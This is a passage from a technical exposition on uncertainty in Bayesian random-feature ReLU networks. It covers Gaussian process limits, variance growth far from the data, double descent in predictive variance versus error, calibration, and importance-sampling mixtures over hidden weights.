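Work from 2026 uses this remedy only partly. *GUIDE-FBO* (2026), a method for optimisation across several devices, takes the mean from an exact Gaussian process and the random variation around it from a random-feature regression. This protects the mean, but the predicted variance can still be too small. *Feature Space Adaptation for Effortless Gaussian Process Flows* (2026) applies Matheron's rule but uses feature products in the correction too, so it conditions the finite-feature model itself. *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) draws directly from the finite-feature posterior. Such optimisation runs often use far fewer evaluations than features, in which case little variance is lost.

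The risk is greater when features are used to save computation on long data sets. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) uses the readout formula inside an attention layer, the part of a language model that combines information across tokens (pieces of text). The layer inverts a matrix whose size is the number of features instead of the sequence length. This saves computation only when there are fewer features than tokens, which is also when starvation is worst.

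Radji and Maillard (2026), in *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning*, reward a learning agent for visiting states where the readout variance v(x) is high. The reward is ½ log(1 + v(x)/γ²), the expected information about f from an observation at x. They bound the error that random features cause in the variance, and conclude that larger data sets need fewer features. The proof assumes that the ridge penalty, which equals the noise variance in their model, grows in proportion to n. If we hold the noise variance fixed instead, the ratio of penalty to n falls and the bound grows as n², so it does not rule out starvation.

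### Infinitely many units

With s² = 1/p, the output f(x) = Σ_j w_j max(0, θ_j·x) is a sum of p independent terms with mean zero, each of size about 1/√p. As p grows, the central limit theorem applies to this sum, and jointly to the outputs at any finite list of inputs, which gives Neal's Gaussian process limit. Parhi, Bohra and colleagues (2024) note in *Random ReLU Neural Networks as Non-Gaussian Processes* that Neal proved this for bounded activation functions. The ReLU is unbounded, but with Gaussian hidden weights its output has finite variance, which is enough for the theorem.

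For a fixed draw of Θ, the prior is already Gaussian at every p, with kernel s²φ(x)·φ(x'). Taking p to infinity makes this kernel stop depending on the draw, because it is an average over p independent units and converges to

k(x, x') = E[max(0, θ·x) max(0, θ·x')]

When θ is a standard Gaussian vector, we can compute this expectation exactly. Only the part of θ in the plane containing x and x' matters. Write that part in polar coordinates, with length r and angle a measured from x, and let t be the angle between x and x'. The product inside the expectation is |x||x'| r² cos(a) cos(a − t), and both units are on when a lies between t − π/2 and π/2. The average over r contributes a factor of 2, since E[r²] = 2, and the angle has density 1/(2π). This leaves

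k(x, x') = (|x||x'|/π) ∫ cos(a) cos(a − t) da = |x||x'| (sin t + (π − t) cos t) / (2π)

The kernel equals |x|²/2 when the inputs coincide and |x||x'|/(2π) when they are at right angles. It is zero when they point in opposite directions, because no hidden unit without a bias is active for both. Cho and Saul introduced it as one of the arc-cosine kernels. Using it in the kernel form of the prediction gives the exact answer for a network with infinitely many random hidden units and a finite data set. The limits are different when n grows along with p.

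A network with a finite number of units p differs from this process in several ways. The most obvious is random error in the kernel. For an input of length 1, the prior variance is 0.5, and its estimate from p units has a standard deviation of √(1.25/p). This standard deviation is about 22% of the true variance with 100 units and about 2% with 10,000.

A finite network also confines the function to a space of at most p dimensions, which causes variance starvation. In addition, independently drawn features are not spread evenly. For Fourier features, Liu, Song and Djurić (2026), in *Variational Orthogonal Random Features for Online Gaussian Processes*, point out that the drawn frequencies often cluster and leave parts of the spectrum uncovered. Their method uses a prior under which the frequencies repel one another. On a stream of 6.86 million flight records, it gave better predictions and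 probabilistic scores than other Gaussian process methods for streaming data.

The Gaussian limit also depends on the prior for the readout weights. Parhi and colleagues prove that some heavy-tailed priors with infinite variance lead to a non-Gaussian limit. A few large weights then dominate the sum at any width, so the central limit theorem no longer applies.

### Far from the data

As α goes to infinity along the ray αx, each unit in a finite network eventually stays on or stays off. Every feature is then a linear function of α, so the predicted mean is linear in α and the readout variance is quadratic. Without biases, φ(αx) = αφ(x) along the whole ray, so the mean at αx is α times the mean at x, and the readout variance is α² times its value at x.

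Infinite width alone doesn't make the variance grow faster than quadratically, since the arc-cosine kernel gives a prior variance of α²|x|²/2. Faster growth requires new units to keep switching on at ever greater distances.

A one-dimensional calculation shows how the growth rate depends on where the units switch on. Consider units max(0, x − c) with bends at many different positions c, and let q(c) be the prior variance of the readout weights per unit length of c. For a dense set of units, the prior variance of the output is

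v(x) = ∫ q(c) (x − c)² dc, over all c below x

Differentiating twice gives v''(x) = 2Q(x), where Q(x) is the total prior variance of the readout weights whose bends lie below x. There are two main cases:

- **Q levels off at a finite value.** The variance then grows as x². This is what happens in a finite network, and also with bias-free units, whose bends all lie at the origin.
- **The bends continue outwards at a constant density q, starting from 0.** Then Q(x) = qx, and the variance is qx³/3.

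If the evenly spaced bends stop at C, the variance is cubic in x up to C. Beyond C it is quadratic again and equals q(Cx² − C²x + C³/3).

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, derive the same result as the limit of a sum over evenly spaced units. The covariance is the cubic spline kernel, which statisticians had long used to smooth curves. They add its mirror image to cover negative inputs, and for d-dimensional inputs they average the one-dimensional kernels over the coordinates.

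Parhi and colleagues obtain cubic growth in d dimensions without treating the coordinates separately. They scatter the units' switching boundaries uniformly over the whole space, so that a random but finite number of them cross any bounded region. They subtract a linear function to keep the sum over units finite, and the variance at x is then proportional to |x|³. Cubic growth thus requires units at every distance, but it doesn't require infinitely many in any bounded region.

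The predictive variance also still grows cubically after conditioning on the data. If all the training inputs lie between 0 and R, no training point activates a unit whose bend is beyond R, so those units keep their prior variance. They contribute q(x − R)³/3 to the predictive variance at any x beyond R, however many data points there are, so variance starvation cannot occur there.

### What the growth rate does to classification

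In a classifier, confidence is the probability of the more likely class. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) starts from a 2019 theorem by Hein and colleagues that, for almost every input x, the confidence of an ordinary trained ReLU network at αx tends to 1 as α grows. With a single setting of the weights, f grows linearly along the ray and nothing offsets this growth.

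Suppose the readout weights have a Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance S. Written with the logistic function instead of G, the earlier approximation for the probability of label 1 is

logistic( μ(x) / √(1 + πv(x)/8) ), with μ(x) = m·φ(x) and v(x) = φ(x)ᵀSφ(x)

Along a ray, the numerator grows as α and so does the square root, so the ratio tends to a constant. The mean μ(x) is at most |m||φ(x)|, and v(x) is at least λ_min|φ(x)|², where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of S. Together these give the theorem for a Gaussian on the last layer:

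limiting confidence ≤ logistic( |m| / √(πλ_min/8) )

Here φ can be any fixed ReLU network of any depth, and S need not come from Bayes' rule. The paper proves a similar bound for a Gaussian over all the weights. The approximation also leaves the decision boundary unchanged because it preserves the sign of μ(x).

The bound is below 1 but can be close to it. For |m| = 1, it is 0.83 when λ_min = 1 and 0.9999999 when λ_min = 0.01. More data generally make S smaller, which weakens the guarantee. Raising the prior variance lowers confidence far from the training data, but Kristiadi and colleagues note that it also lowers confidence on and around the data, where high confidence may be justified.

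With cubic variance, the standard deviation grows as α^1.5 while the mean grows only as α, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation shrinks as 1/√α and the confidence falls to one half. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension*, Kristiadi and colleagues generalize this to C classes and prove that the confidence tends to 1/C. They add a Gaussian process with their cubic kernel to a trained Bayesian network. The kernel is close to zero near the origin, where they assume the data lie, so the predictions there barely change. The theorem relies on a linear approximation of the network in its weights and an approximate formula for the class probabilities.

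The limit can be a long way off. Suppose a bias-free network has mean 2 and readout variance 0.01 at some input x of length 1, and let the cubic term add 0.01α³/3 at αx. The confidence is then:

| α | Single setting of the weights | Quadratic variance | Quadratic plus cubic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.996 |
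| 10,000 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.635 |

In this example the quadratic variance makes no practical difference, and the cubic term takes effect only at distances that few real inputs would reach. A larger coefficient would take effect at shorter distances but would also add more variance near the data.

Kristiadi and colleagues scaled up the test images from four image data sets. Without the extra process, the Bayesian network's confidence did not reach the uniform level, and on handwritten digits it stayed far above the ideal 0.1. With the process, the confidence reached the uniform level at moderate scalings.

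They also tested whether the method flags images from other data sets. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images, the Bayesian network trained on digits wrongly accepted 24.8% of the unfamiliar images, while the extended network accepted 3.9%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the extension lowered the rate only from 29.8% to 29.6%. Tuning the kernel on artificial noise images lowered the CIFAR-10 rate to 24.2% but slightly worsened calibration on familiar images.

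These foreign images are not far from the training data in the theorem's sense. The input-space cubic kernel is nearly zero close to the data, so for inputs like these Kristiadi and colleagues also had to apply the kernel to the activations of the network's hidden layers.

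## Does the predicted uncertainty match the actual error?

The predictive variance is computed from the model's assumptions, so it can differ from the actual error, which depends on the function that generated the data. If the true readout weights came from the Gaussian prior, and γ² and s² were right, the predictive variance would match the average squared error at every input. Real targets are rarely generated this way, so the agreement needs checking.

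### Two averages, and how to estimate them

Suppose each output equals a true function of x plus noise of variance τ². The model's noise variance γ² may differ from τ². The comparison uses two averages over new inputs:

- V, the predictive variance, which is the readout variance plus γ².
- R, the squared error of the predictive mean against a new output. It equals the squared distance to the true function plus τ².

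If the errors are roughly Gaussian, 95% intervals contain about 95% of new outputs when V = R, about 83% when R is twice V, and about 67% when R is four times V.

Leaving out one training point gives an estimate of both. Let r = γ²/s² be the ridge penalty. The fitted training outputs are ŷ = Hy with H = Φ(ΦᵀΦ + rI)⁻¹Φᵀ, and the diagonal entry h_i of H, called the leverage of point i, is the readout variance at x_i divided by γ². Let v_i be the readout variance at x_i before the model sees point i. The one-point updating formula gives

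γ²h_i = v_i − v_i²/(γ² + v_i) = γ²v_i/(γ² + v_i)

so the predictive variance for the held-out output is γ² + v_i = γ²/(1 − h_i). Seeing y_i moves the mean a fraction h_i of the way towards y_i, so the held-out error is the training residual divided by 1 − h_i.

The leverages add up to the trace of H, which statisticians call the effective number of parameters, df. It is never larger than n or p. When all the leverages are about equal, each is close to df/n, and

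V ≈ γ² / (1 − df/n)

R ≈ (‖y − ŷ‖²/n) / (1 − df/n)²

Statisticians call the estimate of R generalised cross-validation. The two quantities can differ mainly because of the squared factor in R.

### The limiting formula for random features

Baek and colleagues compare V and R in the proportional regime, where n, d and p grow together at fixed ratios. Their inputs lie uniformly on a sphere of radius √d. The true function is a constant, plus a linear function with squared slope length F₁², plus a random nonlinear function with variance F*². With n proportional to d there are too few points to learn the nonlinear part, so it behaves like noise, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

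ρ = F₁² / (F*² + τ²)

Hidden unit j computes max(0, θ_j·x/√d), where θ_j is random and scaled so that θ_j·x/√d is close to a standard Gaussian. The ridge penalty is r = (np/d)λ with λ fixed, and γ² is the marginal-likelihood estimate, yᵀ(y − ŷ)/n.

They write the limit of V in terms of two functions of a complex variable. Eliminating those functions leaves real equations:

V = F₁²/(1 + t) + F*² + τ²

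df/d = t/ζ² + t/(1 + t)

(1 − df/p)(1 − df/n) = λt/μ₁²

The unknowns are df and a number t ≥ 0, which grows as the model learns more of the linear part. The activation function enters through μ₁², the strength of its linear part under a standard Gaussian input, and ζ² = μ₁²/μ*², where μ*² is the strength of its nonlinear part. For the ReLU, μ₁² = 0.25, μ*² = 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091 and ζ² ≈ 2.75.

V always lies between F*² + τ² and the total variance of the outputs around their mean, F₁² + F*² + τ², so it cannot diverge.

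In these equations, raising the penalty λ lowers t, which raises V. A heavier penalty leaves more of the outputs unexplained, so the estimated noise variance increases. If γ² were fixed in advance, a heavier penalty would instead tighten the prior and lower V. Baek and colleagues correctly state in a proposition that V never decreases as λ increases, but they state the reverse in their proof and discussion.

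### What happens when p reaches n

As λ goes to zero, the last of the three equations gives df equal to the smaller of n and p. The model then uses all its parameters, or as many as there are data points if that is fewer.

Take p below n. The fit is ordinary least squares, and V tends to the variance that the best combination of the p features would leave unexplained even with unlimited data. The estimated noise variance is too small by the factor 1 − p/n, because the p fitted weights absorb part of the scatter. The readout variance makes up for exactly this shortfall. The actual error gets no such cancellation:

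R = V / (1 − p/n)

Once p exceeds n, V stops depending on p, because df stays at n. Differentiating the limiting formula for the training fit with respect to log λ, and inserting the result into the leave-one-out estimate, gives

R = R_∞ + V·n/(p − n)

where R_∞ is the error of an infinitely wide network. The second term is the cost of having only one finite draw of random features.

R diverges as p approaches n from either side, while V stays finite. Near p = n, some directions in weight space have almost no influence on the training outputs. Fitting the remaining variation in those outputs therefore requires very large weights along these directions, which make predictions on other inputs inaccurate. *The generalization error of random features regression* (Mei and Montanari, 2019) proves that the error diverges and gives its exact limit for all ratios of n, p and d. This pattern, in which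 the error rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold and then falls a second time, is known as double descent.

There is also a problem at finite size that does not appear in the limit. When p = n is finite and λ goes to zero, the estimated noise variance goes to zero while the readout variance, as a multiple of γ², stays bounded. V then goes to zero although the error remains large. Baek and colleagues observed numerical instability at this point and trace it to the order of the limits.

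### The ReLU simulation

Baek and colleagues tested their formula on ReLU features with d = 100, n = 300 and a noiseless linear target with F₁² = 1. The values of V from 20 simulations stayed close to the formula. In wide networks, V was far above the actual error, so the intervals were much too wide.

The equations above show how the mismatch changes with width in the same setting. The values below are for a vanishing penalty, and the last column assumes Gaussian errors.

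| Hidden units p | Predictive variance V | Actual error R | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.448 | 0.672 | 89% |
| 200 | 0.228 | 0.685 | 74% |
| 290 | 0.151 | 4.52 | 28% |
| 310 | 0.145 | 4.37 | 28% |
| 600 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 93% |
| 3,000 | 0.145 | 0.044 | above 99.9% |
| infinite | 0.145 | 0.028 | above 99.9% |

The same model is badly overconfident near the interpolation threshold and underconfident at large widths. It has the right coverage at about 670 hidden units, but only because the curves happen to cross there.

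Baek and colleagues also looked at how much the squared distance to the true function and V − τ² vary from one data set to the next. They drew 10,000 data sets from a linear model with noise variance 0.2 and plotted a histogram of each quantity. Both histograms looked Gaussian. They hardly overlapped near p = n, so the disagreement there is not limited to a few unusual data sets.

They conjecture that the predicted variance and the error both have Gaussian fluctuations of order 1/d, and that the predicted variance fluctuates less than the error for p up to n. They have no proof, and the standard theorems on random matrices do not seem to cover this case.

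### Intervals for the function itself

An interval for the true function uses only the readout variance. Baek and colleagues raise this as a possible objection to their comparison and reply that the readout variance does even worse when p is below n.

At a vanishing penalty, the readout variance is V·p/n. In the table's first row it is 0.149, against an error of 0.672, and a 95% interval for the function covers it about 64% of the time. With more data and the same features, the readout variance goes to zero while the error approaches the part of the function that the features cannot represent, so coverage of the function also goes to zero. Intervals for new outputs avoid this problem because the estimated γ² includes the misfit.

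That is also why V and R agree when n is much larger than p. But R approaches V slowly as n/p grows. It is twice V when n is twice p, and still 10% larger than V when n is 11 times p. Baek and colleagues consider the required growth in sample size unreasonable for many learning problems.

### The signal-to-noise threshold for very wide networks

Let p go to infinity first, with n/d fixed. The kernel φ(x)·φ(x')/p then has a simple approximate form. Two different random inputs in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so only the constant and linear parts of the kernel matter between them. The nonlinear part shows up only when an input meets itself:

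φ(x)·φ(x')/p ≈ μ₀² + μ₁² x·x'/d + (μ*² if x = x')

Here μ₀ is the average output of the activation function. For the ReLU, the three parts at x = x' are 0.159, 0.25 and 0.091, which add up to the arc-cosine kernel's value of 0.5.

A term that appears only when an input meets itself acts exactly like observation noise. The wide network is thus a Bayesian linear regression with an assumed signal-to-noise ratio of

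μ₁² / (μ*² + nλ/d)

V matches R when this assumed ratio equals the true ratio ρ, which happens at λ = (μ₁²/ρ − μ*²)·d/n. This penalty also gives the smallest error. The assumed ratio is largest at λ = 0, where it equals ζ², so a matching penalty exists only if ρ is at most ζ². Baek and colleagues write this threshold as if it also depended on n/d, but n/d cancels in their expression.

For ReLU features, then, the dividing line is a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2.75. Three cases with n = 3d and F₁² = 1 show the consequences:

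- **No noise.** The best penalty is zero, and V is 0.145 against an error of 0.028. The variance is 5.2 times too large.
- **ρ = 5.** The best penalty is again zero. V is 0.345 and R is 0.292, so a 95% interval covers about 97% of new outputs.
- **ρ = 1/5.** At a vanishing penalty V is 5.14 and R is 6.64, so coverage is about 92%. At λ = 0.386 both equal 5.65.

The mismatch at ρ = 5 is mild for new outputs because most of the variance is real noise. Baek and colleagues subtract the noise variance τ² from both sides, which makes the mismatch look larger, at 0.145 against 0.092. They also computed the ratio of error to variance at finite widths, using the penalty that minimises the error. The ratio stayed below 1 over a wide range of p when ρ = 5, while the Bayesian variance did better in the high-noise case. They suggest that overly wide posteriors in large, nearly noiseless models may help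 explain the cold posterior effect, the finding that artificially sharpened posteriors sometimes predict better.

### Choosing the penalty by marginal likelihood

So far we have used the marginal likelihood to choose only γ², and have chosen λ separately. A short calculation shows that if we also use it to choose λ, the gap between V and R disappears.

Let g_i be the eigenvalues of I − H, let a_i be the components of y along the corresponding eigenvectors, and let ḡ = 1 − df/n be the average of the g_i. The leave-one-out estimates become

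V = Σg_i a_i² / (nḡ) and R = Σg_i² a_i² / (nḡ²)

With γ² at its best value, the log marginal likelihood is, up to a constant,

−(n/2) log Σg_i a_i² + ½ Σ log g_i

Each eigenvalue has the form g_i = r/(r + k_i), where k_i is an eigenvalue of ΦΦᵀ, so its derivative with respect to log r is g_i(1 − g_i). Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives Σg_i² a_i² / Σg_i a_i² = ḡ, which is the condition V = R.

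At any penalty where the marginal likelihood peaks, the average predictive variance V equals the cross-validated error R. If a heavier penalty would raise the marginal likelihood, R exceeds V and the intervals are too short. If a lighter penalty would raise it, the intervals are too wide. The peak in the error also disappears when the penalty maximizes the marginal likelihood, because R then equals V, and V cannot exceed the variance of the outputs. In the wide, low-noise case, the marginal likelihood keeps rising as the penalty falls to zero, so no penalty makes V equal R and the intervals stay too wide.

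This result depends on tuning both γ² and the penalty. *Monotonicity and Double Descent in Uncertainty Estimation with Gaussian Processes* (Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where the noise variance stays fixed and only the prior scale adapts. The number of input dimensions d grows in proportion to n, and the theorem assumes that the outputs are noise with variance 1, unrelated to the inputs.

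With the prior scale at its best value, the marginal likelihood improves steadily as d grows, for any fixed γ² below a limit. For a linear kernel, this limit equals the true noise variance. The pattern was also checked on real data sets whose inputs had been rescaled to be uncorrelated with unit variance. When the prior scale was held fixed instead, the marginal likelihood eventually worsened. Appending columns of random numbers to 30 input variables from a set of CT scans improved the marginal likelihood, but appending zeros or copies of the existing columns did not.

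Noise columns improve the marginal likelihood because they make the linear kernel's prior behave like extra observation noise. With many independent input columns, different inputs are nearly orthogonal, so the kernel matrix approaches a multiple of the identity. As d/n grows, the best prior scale in the paper's formula tends to 1 − γ², which brings the total assumed noise to γ² + (1 − γ²) = 1, the true value. The added columns therefore compensate for a noise variance that was fixed too low, but they don't improve predictions of the outputs, which are unpredictable.

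Held-out losses, by contrast, can show double descent. Hodgkinson and colleagues split the expected squared loss of a function drawn from the posterior into the squared error of the posterior mean and the posterior variance, which can never exceed the prior variance. When the posterior variance is small enough, any double descent in the squared error also appears in the loss. In their experiments, the peak persisted even at the prior scale selected by marginal likelihood.

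They warn against using this loss to judge uncertainty. At a fixed ridge penalty, γ² does not affect the mean, but increasing it adds variance and so raises the loss. The loss is therefore lowest for a model that reports no uncertainty. The average log-likelihood of held-out outputs under the posterior does not have this flaw. At a fixed ridge penalty, it is highest when γ² equals the squared error of the mean.

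### Accuracy and calibration in classification

Calibration is the natural test for class labels. Among all inputs for which a classifier gives label 1 probability 0.75, label 1 should occur 75% of the time. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) defines the calibration at 0.75 as 0.75 minus the true frequency, so positive values mean overconfidence.

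They compute it exactly in the proportional regime for random features with a smooth S-shaped activation, with labels from a noisy logistic model and n = 2d. They also run simulations with d = 200, averaged over 30 trials. They vary p and compare ordinary logistic regression, which uses one setting of the readout weights, with a Bayesian average over the readout posterior.

With a vanishing penalty, the error rate and overconfidence of logistic regression both peak at the point where the features can first separate the two classes perfectly. The calibration error there reaches 0.25, the worst possible value, because a label given a probability of 0.75 is correct only half the time.

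Tuning the penalty gives different results depending on the target:

| Penalty chosen to | Error rate | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the error rate | Lowest, no peak | Overconfident, still with a peak |
| Minimise the held-out log loss | Slightly higher | Better, but moves from over- to underconfident as p grows |
| Maximise the marginal likelihood | Close to the log-loss choice | Close to zero at every width, no peak |

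The first row is surprising because a penalty that removes double descent from the error leaves it in the uncertainty. Averaging over the readout posterior at that penalty still leaves the Bayesian classifier overconfident, and its error rate differs from that of logistic regression by only about 0.00001. The benefit comes from the choice of penalty, as it does in regression.

Temperature scaling can also give good calibration, as an alternative to the marginal likelihood. It divides a trained classifier's score by a constant chosen to minimise the loss on held-out data. Applied to the classifier with the lowest error rate, it gave a calibration error of around 0.1% and removed the peak. Clarté and colleagues consider this the best overall combination. It avoids sampling a high-dimensional posterior but needs held-out labels.

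The Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian around the logistic regression solution, was less reliable. It always lowers confidence, which improves calibration when logistic regression is overconfident but worsens it when logistic regression is already well calibrated, as it is after tuning on the log loss.

A model's probabilities can be well calibrated on average but wrong for individual inputs. Clarté and colleagues therefore also measure how much the best achievable probability varies among inputs to which the model assigns the same probability. After temperature scaling, this variation still rose near the interpolation threshold, although the average calibration no longer peaked there.

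### Allowing the prior and likelihood to be partly wrong

The mismatches above arise because the model is wrong about the function or the noise. The adjusted intervals of Caprio and colleagues, which allow for such errors, rest on bounds for the lowest and highest predictive densities that the contamination permits. With η again the arbitrary fraction of the likelihood, ε that of the prior, and ℓ(y*) the ordinary Gaussian predictive density, they prove

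lowest density ≤ (1 − η) ℓ(y*)

highest density ≥ (1 − η) ℓ(y*) + η u(y*)

where u is any probability density. They conclude that moderate contamination of the prior and likelihood has roughly the same effect as contaminating the Gaussian prediction directly, which leads to the adjusted level (1 − α)/(1 − η).

The inequalities point in the optimistic direction, since the lowest density may be far below its bound. The prior fraction ε does not appear in the bounds at all, but it matters in the exact expression. With η = 0, their derivation gives the lowest density as ℓ(y*) times

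(1 − ε)p(y) / ( (1 − ε)p(y) + ε L_max )

where p(y) is the marginal likelihood and L_max the largest likelihood that any weights can reach. In the two-unit example with training points (1, 1) and (2, 2), p(y) is 0.086 and L_max is 0.637. A prior contamination of 5% then multiplies the density by 0.72. No bounded interval can have a guaranteed probability of 90%, yet the adjusted interval is the ordinary 90% interval because η is zero.

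This gets worse with more data, because the ratio of p(y) to L_max typically shrinks as n grows, and does so exponentially in the proportional regime. For any fixed ε, the lowest density therefore goes to zero everywhere, so the bound is still true but not very informative.

The adjusted intervals are still useful as a correction if η is chosen using held-out labels. Restoring 95% coverage in the table above would take η ≈ 3.4% for 100 units and about 4.9% for 200 units. None of those labels is contaminated, so η only compensates for the gap between V and R. Because η can only lengthen intervals, it doesn't help wide networks whose intervals are already too long.

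Caprio and colleagues use the density bounds to bound the predictive variance. The lowest variance is at most (1 − η)V. For the highest, they truncate the Gaussian at three standard deviations on each side, which gives a lower bound of about 1.2V when η is 10%. Both bounds are constant multiples of V, so they peak at the same p as V. Caprio and colleagues conclude that the predictive variance keeps the double descent of random-feature models.

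Their corollary assumes without proof that V has such a peak, and the limiting formula contradicts this. At any fixed λ > 0, adding hidden units raises both t and df. If γ² comes from the marginal likelihood, V = F₁²/(1 + t) + F*² + τ² falls steadily with p. If γ² is fixed in advance, V = γ²/(1 − df/n) rises steadily with p. V has no peak at p = n in either case, so the bounds of Caprio and colleagues also change steadily with p.

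The variance that peaks at p = n in their experiments is the variation in the fitted prediction when the training data and random features are redrawn many times. It is part of the actual error R, but a single Bayesian posterior, computed from one data set and one draw of features, does not measure it. Their experiment with corrupted labels likewise records the squared error on test data. Its peak grew with the share of corrupted labels and stayed at p = n, as one would expect from the factor 1/(1 − p/n) in R.

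## Averaging over many draws of the hidden weights

Every variance derived so far is conditional on a single draw of Θ. In Fisher and Marzouk's finite-list model, Θ takes one of J known values Θ_1, …, Θ_J with prior probabilities P_1, …, P_J, and the readout weights keep their Gaussian prior.

### The mixture formula

Because Θ can take only J values, the integral over the hidden weights becomes a sum:

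p(y* | x*, data) = Σ_j p(Θ_j | data) · p(y* | x*, data, Θ_j)

Given Θ_j, the network is a linear regression on known features, so the last factor is the Gaussian from the fixed-feature formula. Call its mean μ_j and its variance v_j + γ², where v_j is the readout variance under draw j. The other factor follows from Bayes' rule. The probability of the training outputs given Θ_j is the marginal likelihood L_j, and therefore

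p(Θ_j | data) = ω_j = P_j L_j / Σ_k P_k L_k

The posterior predictive is a mixture of J Gaussians with mixture weights ω_j. The ω_j depend on the training data but not on x*, so they need computing only once. The mixture has

- mean μ̄ = Σ_j ω_j μ_j
- variance γ² + Σ_j ω_j v_j + Σ_j ω_j (μ_j − μ̄)²

The last term is the variance between draws.

We return to the two-unit example, with training points (1, 1) and (2, 2), s² = 1 and γ² = 0.25. Draw A has the units max(0, x) and max(0, −x), as before. Draw B has max(0, 0.5x) and max(0, −x), and each draw has prior probability one half. Under draw B, the features at the training points are (0.5, 0) and (1, 0), so the first readout weight has posterior precision 1.25/0.25 + 1 = 6 and posterior mean 2.5/(0.25·6) = 1.667.

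| | Draw A | Draw B |
|---|---|---|
| Log marginal likelihood | −2.450 | −3.014 |
| Mixture weight | 0.637 | 0.363 |
| Mean at x = 3 | 2.857 | 2.5 |
| Readout variance at x = 3 | 0.429 | 0.375 |

The mixture mean at x = 3 is 0.637·2.857 + 0.363·2.5 = 2.728. The variance before noise is 0.409 within draws plus 0.029 between them. At x = −3 both draws give a mean of 0 and a readout variance of 9, so averaging leaves both unchanged.

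Draws A and B can represent exactly the same functions, because a larger readout weight makes up for the halved hidden weight. More data on the line y = x therefore never rule out either draw, and their mixture weights settle at about 0.69 and 0.31. In contrast, a draw whose units are both off for positive inputs has a log marginal likelihood of −10.45 on the original two points, which would give it a mixture weight of 0.0002 next to A and B. If each training point is observed a second time, its weight falls to about 10⁻⁸.

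### What 200,000 random draws gave

Fisher and Marzouk applied the formula to two-layer ReLU networks without biases. They drew J = 200,000 sets of hidden weights from a Gaussian, gave each set equal prior probability, and set s² = 1/p and γ² = 0.01. The inputs were standard Gaussian vectors with d = 10, 100 or 1,000, and both n and p ranged from half of d to twice d. The outputs had unit variance, but the paper gives no function relating them to the inputs. The scale of the hidden weights was meant to give the prior predictive distribution unit variance, but it instead gives each hidden unit's output unit variance, and the prior variance of the network's output is π/(π − 1) ≈ 1.47.

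They counted a draw as significant if its mixture weight exceeded 10⁻⁶. At d = 10, up to 98% of the draws were significant for several choices of n and p. At the larger input dimensions, when n was close to p, often only one draw was significant and the prediction had a single peak. Away from n = p, many predictions had several peaks.

Their explanation is based on the interpolation threshold. If p is well above n, the readout can fit the training data under almost any draw, so many draws have a high marginal likelihood. If n is well above p, no draw fits well, and many fit about equally poorly. Near n = p, one or a few draws have a much higher marginal likelihood than the rest. The spread of the log marginal likelihood across draws was largest at n = p and was larger when the noise variance was smaller.

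The 98% figure is easy to misread because the cut-off is only a fifth of the average mixture weight, which is 5·10⁻⁶ with 200,000 draws. If nearly every draw exceeds the cut-off, the data have barely changed the draws' relative weights, and the average over Θ is close to an average over the prior. This is unsurprising with at most 20 training points.

### A finite list as an estimate of a continuous prior

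The list stands in for a continuous Gaussian prior, and the error of this approximation can be estimated. Under the continuous prior, the posterior average of any quantity h(Θ) is

E[h(Θ) L(Θ)] / E[L(Θ)]

where both expectations are over the prior. Replacing each expectation by an average over J prior draws gives Σ_j ω_j h(Θ_j), with ω_j = L_j / Σ_k L_k. If h(Θ) is the Gaussian predictive density for a given Θ, this is the mixture formula. Statisticians call the method importance sampling: draw from one distribution, here the prior, and reweight the draws to represent another, here the posterior.

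Its accuracy depends on how unequal the mixture weights are. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, measure this by

D = E[L²] / E[L]²

which is 1 if all draws have the same marginal likelihood and grows as the posterior moves away from the prior. For any quantity between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most 4D/J. The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size, 1/Σ_j ω_j², which is approximately J/D. It equals J for equal mixture weights and 1 when a single draw has all the weight. For draws A and B it is 1.86.

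Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a sharper threshold. Let KL be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, which equals the posterior average of log(L/E[L]). They prove that about e^KL draws are necessary and sufficient, provided that the log of the weight varies little around its average under the posterior. The result also covers weights normalised to sum to one, as in the mixture. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) shows that above this threshold the error bound falls only as J^(−1/4), where J is the number of draws, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many draws.

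To estimate this roughly for networks, suppose the log marginal likelihood is approximately Gaussian across prior draws, with standard deviation S. The posterior then favours draws whose log marginal likelihood is S standard deviations above average, and KL = S²/2.

| S | Draws needed, e^(S²/2) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 5 | about 270,000 |
| 10 | about 5·10²¹ |

Under the same assumption, having 98% of draws significant at d = 10 implies S ≈ 0.7, so a handful of draws would be enough. At S ≈ 5, a list of 200,000 draws is too small. With 1,000 data points, S ≈ 5 is a standard deviation of only 0.005 per point.

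### Why the list degenerates as data accumulate

The log marginal likelihood is a sum of n terms, each the log predictive density of one training point given the earlier ones. When draws of the hidden weights predict differently, their sums differ more as terms are added, so S grows with n, as Fisher and Marzouk observed.

Sanz-Alonso and Wang calculate the growth exactly for linear models with Gaussian noise. If the data measure k directions of the unknowns with noise standard deviation γ, D grows as γ^(−k) as γ goes to zero. They checked this with k = 5, repeating each estimate 400 times. A single draw frequently took nearly all the weight when they increased the number of draws as γ⁻⁴, and much less often when they increased it as γ⁻⁶. Repeating every measurement n times has the same effect as dividing γ by √n, so the number of draws has to grow as n^(k/2).

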